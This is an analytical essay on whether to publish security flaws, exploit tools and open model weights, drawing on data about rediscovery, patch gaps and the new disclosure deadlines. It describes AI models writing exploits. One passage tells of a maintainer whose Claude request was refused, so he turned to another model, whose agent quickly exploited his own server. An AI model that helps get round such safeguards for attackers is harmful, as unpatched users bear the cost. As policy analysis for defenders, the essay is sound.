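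For defenders too, it matters whether they would have had the knowledge without publication and whether they can apply it. A warning adds little if they already know about the danger, and a large platform such as Facebook may well discover it before attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe then consider how many more people will look for a solution after publication and whether an effective one exists. A superficial weakness is easier to remove than one built into a system's basic design. Sometimes defenders can only detect an attack, and some attacks would overwhelm any defence.

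Finally, a solution has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix it for all visitors at once, but other solutions require many people to act. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than it does with publishing software flaws. Their main reason is that they expect social weaknesses to be harder to patch than software. They offer no measurements and no rule for weighing the factors, so two people could agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

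### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose an intelligence agency could certainly use a new method of attack but had a 90% chance of discovering it without publication. A moderately competent criminal has a 70% chance of being able to use it and a 10% chance of discovering it, while a beginner has a 2% chance of using it and no chance of discovering it. With these invented numbers, publication raises the chance of having a usable attack by 10 percentage points for the agency, 60 for the criminal and 2 for the beginner. AI researchers use the word "uplift" for this kind of gain, which is how much more a person can do with a tool than with the other resources available to them.

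The zone shifts depending on what the researchers publish. A paper with a new insight mostly helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves and can write their own code. Publishing the code also helps less skilled people. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model, and ready-to-run exploit code can help someone with hardly any skill.

The Brown students could reproduce GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper because they had Google's computers and Grover's code. A spammer with one ordinary computer had to wait until somebody published the weights. Withholding the weights therefore did little to stop the governments Howard worried about. It mainly held back people with little money, and only until the students released their copy. Shevlane and Dafoe would still count that as a benefit, since they object to judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

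### One exploit and a model that writes exploits

Suppose Ines, who found the Larkpage flaw, discovers another in a mail server that thousands of companies use. Anyone who sends the server a specially written message can take control of it. She tells the maker and publishes a working exploit on the day the patch comes out. Suppose also a laboratory publishes the weights of a model that can write such exploits for many different programs. The framework gives quite different results for the two releases.

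| Factor | Exploit for one mail server | Open weights of a model that writes exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own discovery | Likely, since they can compare the patched server with the old one | Possible only for those who can train a similar model |
| Sharing among attackers | Easy | Easy, though the files are much larger |
| Ability to use it | High, if the exploit is ready to run | High for people with suitable hardware and some skill |
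| Sufficiency | Enough to enter this server | Enough to attack many programs, though users must still choose targets |
| Turning defence into attack | The patch itself reveals the flaw | A search for flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit |
| What defenders already have | The maker knows of the flaw, but most customers do not | Large companies may have a similar model, but small projects may not |
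| People working on a solution | The maker and sellers of security scanners | The makers of every program in which the model finds a flaw |
| Effective solution | One patch | A patch for each flaw, but none for the model |
| Detection | A rule that recognises this exploit | Harder, since new exploits may look different |
| Spreading the solution | Each company installs one patch | Each company installs many patches, each with its own patch gap |

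Ines's exploit does fairly well in this comparison. Capable attackers gain little from it and a complete fix exists, so most of the danger comes from novices who attack companies that are slow to install the patch. It would do worse if she had published it before the patch was ready.

The result for the model is less clear. It depends on how many flaws defenders find and fix with the model, and how many flaws attackers exploit first. The framework identifies these numbers but can't provide their values.

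### Flaws and tools

An exploit loses value as people patch the program it attacks. Suppose 1,000 companies run the vulnerable mail server, and each month half of those still exposed install the patch. Ines's exploit works against 500 of them after one month and 125 after three. The laboratory's model could still be used against all 1,000, because they also run other programs and may install new versions with new mistakes. Such a tool keeps its value as long as its users can find new flaws.

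AI companies now measure how well their models turn flaws into working exploits. OpenAI, for instance, has tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for this ability, according to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026).

Security researchers have argued over whether to publish individual flaws, and also over whether to publish tools that search for or exploit many flaws. The disputes over tools are the closer precedent for a model that generates dual-use code.

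### SATAN and Metasploit

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, free on the internet. The program probed a network from outside for known flaws and careless settings, then listed what it found. It did not break in, but newspapers were still alarmed. *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection of comments on the program, includes the Oakland Tribune's "It's like randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". The New York Times worried that SATAN found flaws that had no solutions, an objection to the premise that the fix arrives in time. Gallivan (1995) reported in *InternetWorld Diary* that Farmer lost his job at the computer company Silicon Graphics over the project.

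Supporters of SATAN's release relied on the same two premises Zellers later used for Grover. In *Summary*, a March 1995 online message, one user saw no reason for controversy, since a similar scanner, ISS, had been public for two years and hackers already had early copies of SATAN. Administrators could also use SATAN to find and close gaps in their own networks. On the morning of the release, the head of Northwestern University's computer emergency team was already running it, according to The Spokesman-Review.

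SATAN was less convenient for intruders than the comparison with rifles implied. It left obvious traces in the logs of the computers it scanned, and it ran on Unix, which few beginners used. Venema told Computable, a Dutch computer magazine, that half the visitors to SATAN's web pages asked whether it would run on a PC or a Mac, which he took as the sign of a complete layman. Such people had too little skill to be in the Goldilocks zone, while experts who could write their own scanner were above it. O'Reilly later published a handbook on SATAN for administrators, which suggests that they found the program useful, but the handbook's publication doesn't show how many break-ins SATAN caused or prevented.

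In 2003, H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a collection of working exploits in a common format. The format separates the exploit, which gets into a computer, from the payload, the code that runs afterwards, so a user can choose one of each and combine them. Critics complained that Metasploit let unskilled people break into computers, much as Culp had complained about published exploit code. Its supporters replied that criminals already had such tools, and that defenders needed reliable exploits to check whether their patches and alarms worked. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009, and both professional testers and attackers still use it.

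SATAN and Metasploit both depend on people to keep them up to date. SATAN looked for a fixed list of weaknesses, and Metasploit needs someone to write an exploit for each new flaw. Without updates, both would become less useful as users installed patches, just as a single exploit does. A model that writes exploits can attack programs that the model's developers never considered, so it stays useful for longer without updates. The harm from releasing it too early also lasts longer.

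### Using the tool to remove the flaws

Supporters of release reasonably reply that defenders can use the same tool to find and remove flaws. A company can run an exploit-writing model on its own program, as Google's Chrome team did, and fix the flaws it finds before releasing the next version. An attacker who later runs the same model on the program should find far fewer. If companies remove flaws faster than they add them, the tool gradually loses its value for attack, even though nobody can patch the tool itself.

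This reply turns the main objection to releasing tools into an argument for releasing them. A model that finds hundreds of flaws could help software makers fix them all, whereas a single exploit helps fix only one. But each patch takes time to write and install, and attackers with the same model can start work the day it is released. They need only one flaw that defenders missed or have not yet fixed. The reply is therefore much stronger if defenders get the model first. A more capable model may also find flaws that the previous one overlooked, and defenders would then have to fix those before attackers used them.

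The reply does not apply to tools that produce deceptive material. Running GPT-2 or Grover on a newspaper's website would not make its readers harder to fool. Grover could flag a fake article, but someone still had to check each new article with it and persuade readers to believe the result.

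## Whether attackers would get it anyway

Litchfield believed that a capable attacker could have written Slammer's exploit without his help, and Zellers believed much the same about Grover, but neither could prove it. Researchers can at least count how often two people find the same software flaw, because vendors sometimes record both reports. The nearest equivalent for models is the time before someone else releases an equally capable one.

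### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that software contains so many flaws that attackers are unlikely to find the particular one a researcher reports. If so, reporting it may do harm, because the patch alerts attackers to a flaw they would probably have missed. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tested this on 288 flaws that Microsoft announced between 2002 and 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 of them. Ozment read the finders' announcements or emailed them, and confirmed that at least two people had independently found 14 of the 182 (7.7%). The two reports came nine days apart in one case and more than two years apart in another. He thought he had probably missed some rediscoveries, because he could count a second finder only if they came forward while Microsoft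 was still working on the patch.

Ozment suggested several reasons for these coincidences. Finders use similar tools, and when someone discovers a new kind of mistake or a neglected target, others look for more. Between August and October 2004, for instance, finders published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the sort of code in which Larkpage's programmers made their mistake.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, repeated the exercise with 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. In July 2017, Herr and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. They lowered the estimate to 12.7% in October because many of the duplicates in Chrome's records were repeat reports by Google's own testing software or by a single person. The corrected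 rates run from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. The OpenSSL rate is doubtful because OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two groups that found Heartbleed, its most notorious flaw, within days of each other in 2014.

The lowest estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. She used the group as a stand-in for a government that keeps flaws secret in order to use them. Other people had found and made public a median of 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock at the end of each year, and 0.87% at the end of each 90-day period.

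| Source | Flaws | What counted as rediscovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | A second independent finder, credited by Microsoft | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in four open-source programs | A second report to the maker, usually before the patch | 12.7% |
| Ablon | 207 in one group's private stock | Someone else made the flaw public | 5.7% a year |

Much of the difference comes from whose flaws they counted. People who report flaws in Chrome or Android often search the same popular code with the same tools, so they tend to find the same easy flaws. The group Ablon studied wanted flaws that would stay useful, which are probably harder to find. Her test was also stricter, because she would not have counted a flaw as rediscovered if another government had found it and kept quiet.

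Ablon's figure of 5.7% is low even compared with her own data. She estimates that a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average. On the exponential curve she uses, this means a flaw has about a 13.5% chance of becoming public in any one year. The 5.7% is a median, so a few years in which many flaws became public would hardly affect it. The two calculations also may not count quite the same events.

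All of these researchers relied on finders who came forward. They could not observe attackers who keep quiet, the people the premise concerns. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this objection to the RAND figures and also objects to the small dataset. The true overlap between what researchers and criminals find could be larger or smaller than any of these percentages.

### From a yearly rate to a disclosure window

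A finder who keeps a flaw private for 90 days needs to know the chance that someone else will find it in that time. If the yearly chance is *p* and the risk is the same every day, the chance within *d* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/365). With Ablon's yearly figure of 5.7%, the chance within 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4%.

| Yearly chance | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
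| 5.7%, Ablon's median | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20%, a little below the rate for Android | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 90%, an assumed rate | 17% | 43% |

The risk of rediscovery is not constant. Herr and colleagues found that 20.2% of the Android flaws and 9.5% of the Chrome flaws were rediscovered within three months. A constant rate would give 5.9% and 2.8%. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they recorded in these two programs happened in the first month. This could be because some flaws are easy to find, so several people find them at about the same time. But the pattern is also partly a product of the records, since hardly anyone reports a flaw after the patch is out. The risk may therefore last longer than the data suggest.

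Before language models became good at this work, the premise that attackers would get it anyway was false for most flaws. Even for Android, about four in five serious flaws had no second finder on record after 90 days. The records could still justify a deadline, because a maker with dozens of unpatched flaws could expect somebody else to know about a few of them. But they did little to justify publishing an exploit on the grounds that attackers must already have it.

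### After language models joined the search

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that a 90-day window assumes flaws are hard to find. They examined a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had been in widely used code for ten years or more also became several times as frequent. Nobody had reported those flaws in all that time, but now several groups with similar models may find them in the same month.

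In November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both cited rediscovery as a reason for shortening their deadlines. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, wrote that language models had increased the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, find the same bug. Her team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) states, "We are seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery". Neither organisation published the rate.

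The nearest thing to a measurement of how often different people find the same flaw comes from those who receive security reports. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had more than one reporter. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, wrote in the same discussion that different groups were reporting the same flaw within a few days. But another participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, which had not yet called any of them a duplicate.

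Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had marked two of its findings as duplicates by 8 September and 1,670 by 2 November. The November count was 4.4% of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had found, but 23% of the 7,349 entries in the ledger. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by the same date. If all the duplicates were among those, the share was 33%, close to Bagnall's guess.

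This agreement may be a coincidence. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, which probably explains part of the sudden rise, and some duplicates may be flaws that its own models found twice. Bagnall also gave no period for his estimate. But if a third of flaws were found again within 90 days, and the daily chance of rediscovery stayed constant, about 81% would be found again within a year. The table's assumed 90% is therefore not absurd for flaws that models can find, though nobody has yet measured the rate.

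Some maintainers have drawn a stronger conclusion. One participant on the mailing list argued that any model will give a similar answer to the next person who asks a similar question, so developers should treat flaws found by models as already public. That doesn't justify publishing exploit code, because the second person to find a flaw may be another researcher, and a criminal who finds one has good reason not to share it. Publication gives the exploit to everyone, including people who could not have found the flaw even with a model's help. Bagnall himself still wanted makers to coordinate their fixes, because models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit.

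### How far open weights trail closed models

Rebuilding a leading model is much harder than rediscovering a software flaw, which one person with some skill can do, or a model can now do overnight. It takes a company with a great deal of computing power, so most attackers have to wait until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

Evaluators estimate this wait by testing an open model, finding the earliest closed model with similar results, and counting the months between their releases. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, did this for GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, in February. GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were closer to those of a model from December 2025.

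The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and found that open models have consistently trailed closed ones. The Decoder reports that AISI puts the current lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

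Average lags are less useful when a closed model is exceptional. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's separate index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. If open models stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would need roughly 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. The wait may be much shorter. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 had outscored another Anthropic model, Fable 5, on a benchmark for finding known flaws, according to Axios.

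These lags have other weaknesses as evidence about attackers. Two models with the same benchmark score may perform quite differently in an attack on a real company, although Lbath and colleagues found that open models also caught up with closed models within months at finding and confirming flaws in real software. The lags are usually measured from a closed model's release, and its developer may have had it for some time before that. An attacker who downloads an open model's weights still needs suitable hardware.

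More importantly, the lag depends on whether other developers choose to publish their weights. If Z.ai and its competitors stopped, the lag would grow even though nobody had become worse at building models. The figures therefore support the claim that somebody else will soon release a similar model much more than the claim that attackers could have made one themselves.

### The argument from inevitable release

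Developers who publish weights often reason that someone else will soon release an equally capable model, that attackers will use that one, and that withholding their own model would only deprive defenders in the meantime. The argument is suspect because each step can be true for every developer who makes it.

Suppose three laboratories are trying to match a closed model, and each intends to publish its weights. Alder will succeed in May, Birch in July and Cedar in December. Birch and Cedar can each truthfully say that their release will make no difference, because attackers will already have Alder's model. Even Alder can say that withholding its weights would delay attackers by only two months. But if Alder and Birch both held back, attackers would have to wait until December, seven months longer than if everyone published. If all three held back, attackers would have to find another source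 or steal a copy.

Birch's excuse that attackers would get the code anyway works only because Alder publishes, and Alder may be publishing because it expects Birch to. If so, the prediction comes true because the labs act on it, which makes it a poor justification for publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to judge a release as a rule for the whole field.

The obvious reply is that Alder does not control what other companies release. If Alder alone follows the rule, it gives up whatever it would have gained from the release, defenders lose a tool, and attackers get Birch's model in July. Real companies are divided in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable models for exploits, while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for just two weeks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. If the lag is four to seven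 months, restraint by the leading companies delays attackers by about that long, but a company that expects a competitor to publish next week can delay them by at most a week on its own.

The argument that attackers would get the capability anyway is a good one against asking a single laboratory to hold back indefinitely. It is weaker against a rule for everyone, since low compliance is also a reason to seek an agreement or a law. Such a rule is at least conceivable for the most capable models, because few companies can train them, but it would be hopeless for individual software flaws, which thousands of people with ordinary computers can look for.

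Smaller generative tools are more like software flaws, in that attackers could probably get them even if a developer withheld them. Two students made a full-size copy of GPT-2 within months, and anyone who wants to clone a voice can still download a copy of VibeVoice. Another speech model of the same quality would add little to what a scammer can already do. A model that was much more convincing, or simple enough to run on an ordinary phone, could add a lot, and the availability of VibeVoice would not justify releasing it.

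## How long it takes to fix a flaw, and how fast attackers follow

The third premise in the case for publishing exploit code is that the fix reaches users before attackers have a working exploit. The patch window consists of the time the maker takes to write the patch and the patch gap that follows. While the maker is writing the patch, an attacker has to find the flaw unaided or hear about it from someone. During the patch gap, the attacker can also study the patch. Users are safe only if both periods are shorter than the time an attacker needs to turn a hint or a patch into working code.

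### Worms that came after the patch

For years attackers were slow enough that most victims of the big worms could have escaped by installing a patch. Slammer came six months after Microsoft's fix, and Blaster came 26 days after. Blaster used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets one computer run procedures on another, which Microsoft patched on 16 July 2003. Last Stage of Delirium, the Polish group that found the flaw, kept its exploit code private, but a Chinese group, Xfocus, published its own within about ten days. Someone released Blaster on 11 August. Its author also programmed infected computers to flood a Windows Update address from 16 August, which could have cut people off from the patch, but Microsoft retired the address before the flood began.

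In 2017 the gap between patch and attack was longer and the damage worse. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows file sharing on 14 March. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the US National Security Agency's exploit for the flaw. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the exploit was published. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Most of the infected computers ran versions of Windows for which a patch had been available for two months. Microsoft gave owners of the older Windows XP a free patch only after the attack had begun.

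In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012) looked for attacks less noticeable than worms in antivirus records from 11 million computers. They took files known to exploit a particular flaw and checked when each file had first appeared on one of those computers. Attackers had used 18 of the flaws before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

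That result complicates the premise that attackers already have the flaw. Some attackers did have these 18 flaws, but they used them sparingly because every attack risked exposing the flaw, so most users were safe until disclosure. It is unclear how much of the increase came from exploit code, because an advisory and a patch often appeared at about the same time, and either could have helped attackers.

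### Time to exploit in 2026

Security companies track the time to exploit, the number of days from a patch to the first known attack. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) quotes a mean of about 63 days for 2018–19 and a mean of −7 days from Google's *M-Trends 2026* report. The negative figure means that, on average, the first known attack now comes a week before the patch. The mean fell below zero in 2024.

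A negative mean is alarming, but it can occur even when most patches arrive before the attacks. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The mean is −7 days, yet users had five days to install each of those nine patches. The mean also excludes the majority of flaws, which nobody exploits.

Five days is not long, however, and some attackers need much less. Madhavapeddy mentions a flaw in marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, where the first attempt to exploit it came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours.

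Users take weeks to install patches, though the figures for this are older. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as under attack. The 2025 edition found a median of 32 days to fix such flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, and organisations fully fixed only 54% of them during the year.

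Automatic updates help a great deal, but they still leave many systems vulnerable. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, patched a pair of flaws called WP2Shell that let an anonymous attacker take over a site in its default configuration. According to Searchlight Cyber, the company whose researcher found the main flaw, automatic updates went out to many sites at once, yet millions stayed vulnerable. Searchlight had given its own customers a warning and temporary protections two days before the patch. Schneier disliked this sort of privilege when CERT gave it to paying subscribers. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* (2026) reports confirmed attacks three days after the patch.

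### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose again that 1,000 machines run the vulnerable mail server and that owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days, so that 1,000 × 2^(−*t*/30) machines remain unpatched after *t* days. Each day that a machine lacks the patch while attackers have a working exploit is one machine-day of exposure. If attackers have the exploit on the day the patch is released, the total exposure is 1,000 × 30 / ln 2, or about 43,300 machine-days. If the exploit appears *d* days after the patch, the total is smaller by a factor of 2^(*d*/30).

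| When attackers have a working exploit | Machine-days of exposure |
|---|---|
| 7 days before the patch | 50,300 |
| On the day of the patch | 43,300 |
| 30 days after the patch | 21,600 |
| 60 days after the patch | 10,800 |

An exploit that appears on the day of the patch therefore causes twice the exposure of one that appears 30 days later. This is the strongest argument for holding back exploit code after a patch, provided that attackers can't write their own in the meantime. If they can write one in a day, withholding the code for a month reduces exposure by about 2% instead of 50%.

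Installing patches faster reduces exposure as much as delaying the exploit does. If owners patched half the remaining machines every 15 days instead of every 30, an exploit released on the day of the patch would cause 21,600 machine-days of exposure, the same as an exploit released a month later at the slower rate. Neither measure protects machines whose owners never install the patch, and many real machines are never patched. Exposure also doesn't measure the number of attacks, since attackers may use a new exploit heavily in its first week and then lose interest.

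### A rumour of a flaw

Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to serve web pages. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor request files outside the folder a web server is supposed to share. The reporter had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

Before studying the patch, Madhavapeddy asked his own copy of Claude to look for problems in how the library handled file paths, but Claude refused because its safeguards block such work for users without special access. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, complied and found several related flaws. His agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) wrote an exploit that worked against a server on his own machine in under a minute. He had given it a rough direction but no description of the flaw.

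Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly so that other developers could check it, as open-source projects usually do. About ten minutes later, someone was probing his website with the kind of request the fix was meant to block. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the public fix to 14 August. Madhavapeddy released the corrected version on 22 August, so attackers could read the fix for eight days before users could install it.

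The ten-minute probe may have been a coincidence, because automated scanners have sent path traversal requests to web servers for decades, and the Nimda worm used a version of the technique in 2001. The one-minute exploit is stronger evidence, because Madhavapeddy ran the test himself. Still, he knew the code well and knew it contained a real flaw. A stranger acting on a vague rumour would sometimes have a model search for a flaw that didn't exist.

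Earlier research also suggests that a hint greatly helps attackers. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their public descriptions and 7% without them. Newer models can exploit flaws with much less than a full description. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, concluded from the cohttp case that open-source projects need new procedures, because their embargoes (agreements to keep a flaw quiet until a set date) are based on the assumption that outsiders can do little with a hint.

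If a hint is enough to reveal a flaw, coordinated disclosure becomes harder as well as less useful. A maintainer who asks an unusual question on a mailing list or posts an unexplained change may have given the flaw away. Madhavapeddy notes that Google can send small updates straight to Chrome users before attackers have much time to study them. He does not control the computers that run his library, so he has to publish the fix and wait for users to install it.

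### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, the patch gap seemed about to cause a disaster. About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew about them. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which released emergency patches on 21 October for the two flaws now called PHP2Shell.

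The two-year delay fits Schneier's complaint that vendors dismiss a flaw until they see working exploit code. But Calif got the flaw fixed by reporting it privately, without having to publish its exploit.

Attackers were trying to use the flaws before the patch came out. Amazon found attempts dating back to 17 October (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Whoever made them may have found the flaws independently or heard about them. Mass activity began soon after the patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Japan's banks went offline. By 22 October the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Most of the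 exploits posted online worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, one laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had seen attackers take control of an unpatched decoy server 35 times, but he had deliberately set it up to make the attack easy. Two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, had withdrawn earlier reports of successful attacks. The security company Trail of Bits had an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary production servers, but had not released it. No mass exploitation had been publicly reported.

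Reports of smaller attacks came three days later. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the monitoring company GreyNoise counted at least six successful attacks, and another company, Dream, described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers had listed about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet, narrowed the list to 240 in four countries, and broken into 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October. They used their own exploit, written for that make of firewall, and a second flaw that gave them full control.

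A capable group thus needed two or three days after the patch, while less capable attackers had almost no success. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the group only installed a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder return later. A patch installed the following week would stop new break-ins through PHP but would not remove the shell, so even a short delay in patching can have lasting effects.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency was real or the industry overreacted. The outcome alone can't settle that, because the flaws were hard to exploit, many people rushed to patch, and the two firms with good exploits kept them private. Sanabria, a security commentator, attributed much of the outcome to luck in how hard the flaws were to exploit. WP2Shell supports this view, since it worked on any default installation and attackers were using it within three days. If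 PHP2Shell had been as easy to exploit, the same patching effort would probably have come too late for many sites.

In November, a new flaw reopened the route of attack that the patch had closed, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Administrators who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

### The new deadlines

Three weeks after the PHP patch, Project Zero and Anthropic each announced shorter disclosure windows. Since 2021 Project Zero had followed a "90 + 30" rule, which gave a maker 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details so users could install the patch. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes the details on day 90 whether or not there is a patch, and the window will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days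 on 3 January 2028.

Silvanovich explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that the team treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, a model she calls "reasonable, though imperfect". Waiting to publish details after the patch therefore gives users a "false sense of secrecy". The team also uses a set publication date because it reports so many flaws that it no longer has time to argue with makers over whether each one counts as fixed.

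The rules would have different results for Larkpage, whose maker released its patch on day 47. The photographer installed it on day 61 and the dental practice on day 130.

| Project Zero's rule | Details published | Photographer exposed afterwards | Dental practice exposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 30 (from 2021) | Day 77 | 0 days | 53 days |
| 90 days (now) | Day 90 | 0 days | 40 days |
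| 60 days (2027) | Day 60 | 1 day | 70 days |
| 30 days (2028) | Day 30 | 31 days | 100 days |

The present rule keeps Larkpage's flaw private for longer than the old one did. A maker that patches on day 10 now gives its users 80 days to install the fix before the details are published, up from 30 under the old rule. A maker that patches on day 89 gives them one day. Users get an extra day for each day sooner the maker patches, which is a good incentive if the maker controls its own speed.

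With a 30-day deadline, Larkpage's users would spend 17 days with the details public and no patch to install. Project Zero expects makers to get faster before the deadline becomes that short, and it shortened the deadline in steps because they objected to a sudden cut. They warned that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while makers were still improving their procedures. They also feared that makers would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that makers with no hope of meeting the deadline would stop trying.

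In the example of the 1,000 machines, the effect of a shorter deadline depends heavily on the first and last of these objections. Suppose a maker needs 90 days for a patch and a new deadline cuts that to 30. If attackers knew the flaw from the start, this saves 60,000 machine-days of exposure, more than all the exposure that follows the patch. But if the maker still takes 90 days and attackers learn of the flaw only when the finder publishes it on day 30, the deadline adds 60,000 machine-days. Setting a short deadline is therefore a bet that rediscovery is common and that makers can speed up. The evidence for rediscovery is growing, but there is less evidence that makers can fix flaws three times as fast.

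Anthropic's change, announced on 16 November, applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic is shortening its window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer does not answer, it will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic gives much the same reasons as Project Zero, and adds that models can now help write the fixes. It says it will send a patch or temporary protection with its reports where it can.

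Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about what secrecy achieves after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before it shares full technical details. If a maker patches a serious flaw on day 20, Anthropic would hold the details until day 50, while Project Zero's 2028 rule would release them on day 30. The cohttp case supports Project Zero's approach, since an agent needed only a vague direction to write an exploit. But five days after the PHP2Shell patch, the public exploits still mostly failed despite a great many people and models working on the flaw, which supports Anthropic's view that details seem worth withholding when flaws are difficult to exploit.

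They also differ over severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it does but not how likely attackers are to find it, so severity should not change the deadline. Her team already limits its reports to fairly serious flaws. Anthropic allows 15 more days for less serious flaws, which makes sense if maintainers have more reports than they can handle, because the worst flaws then have the earliest deadlines.

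Anthropic and Project Zero both make exceptions for slow repairs. Anthropic will agree on a different timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. In 2001, Schneier wanted similar caution for air traffic control. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in twelve years, according to its policy, including for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors. Project Zero urges hardware makers to prepare other defences, such as temporarily switching off the affected feature, because attackers may find the next flaw first. Both organisations shorten the window to seven days for flaws already under attack.

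### When repairs have to queue

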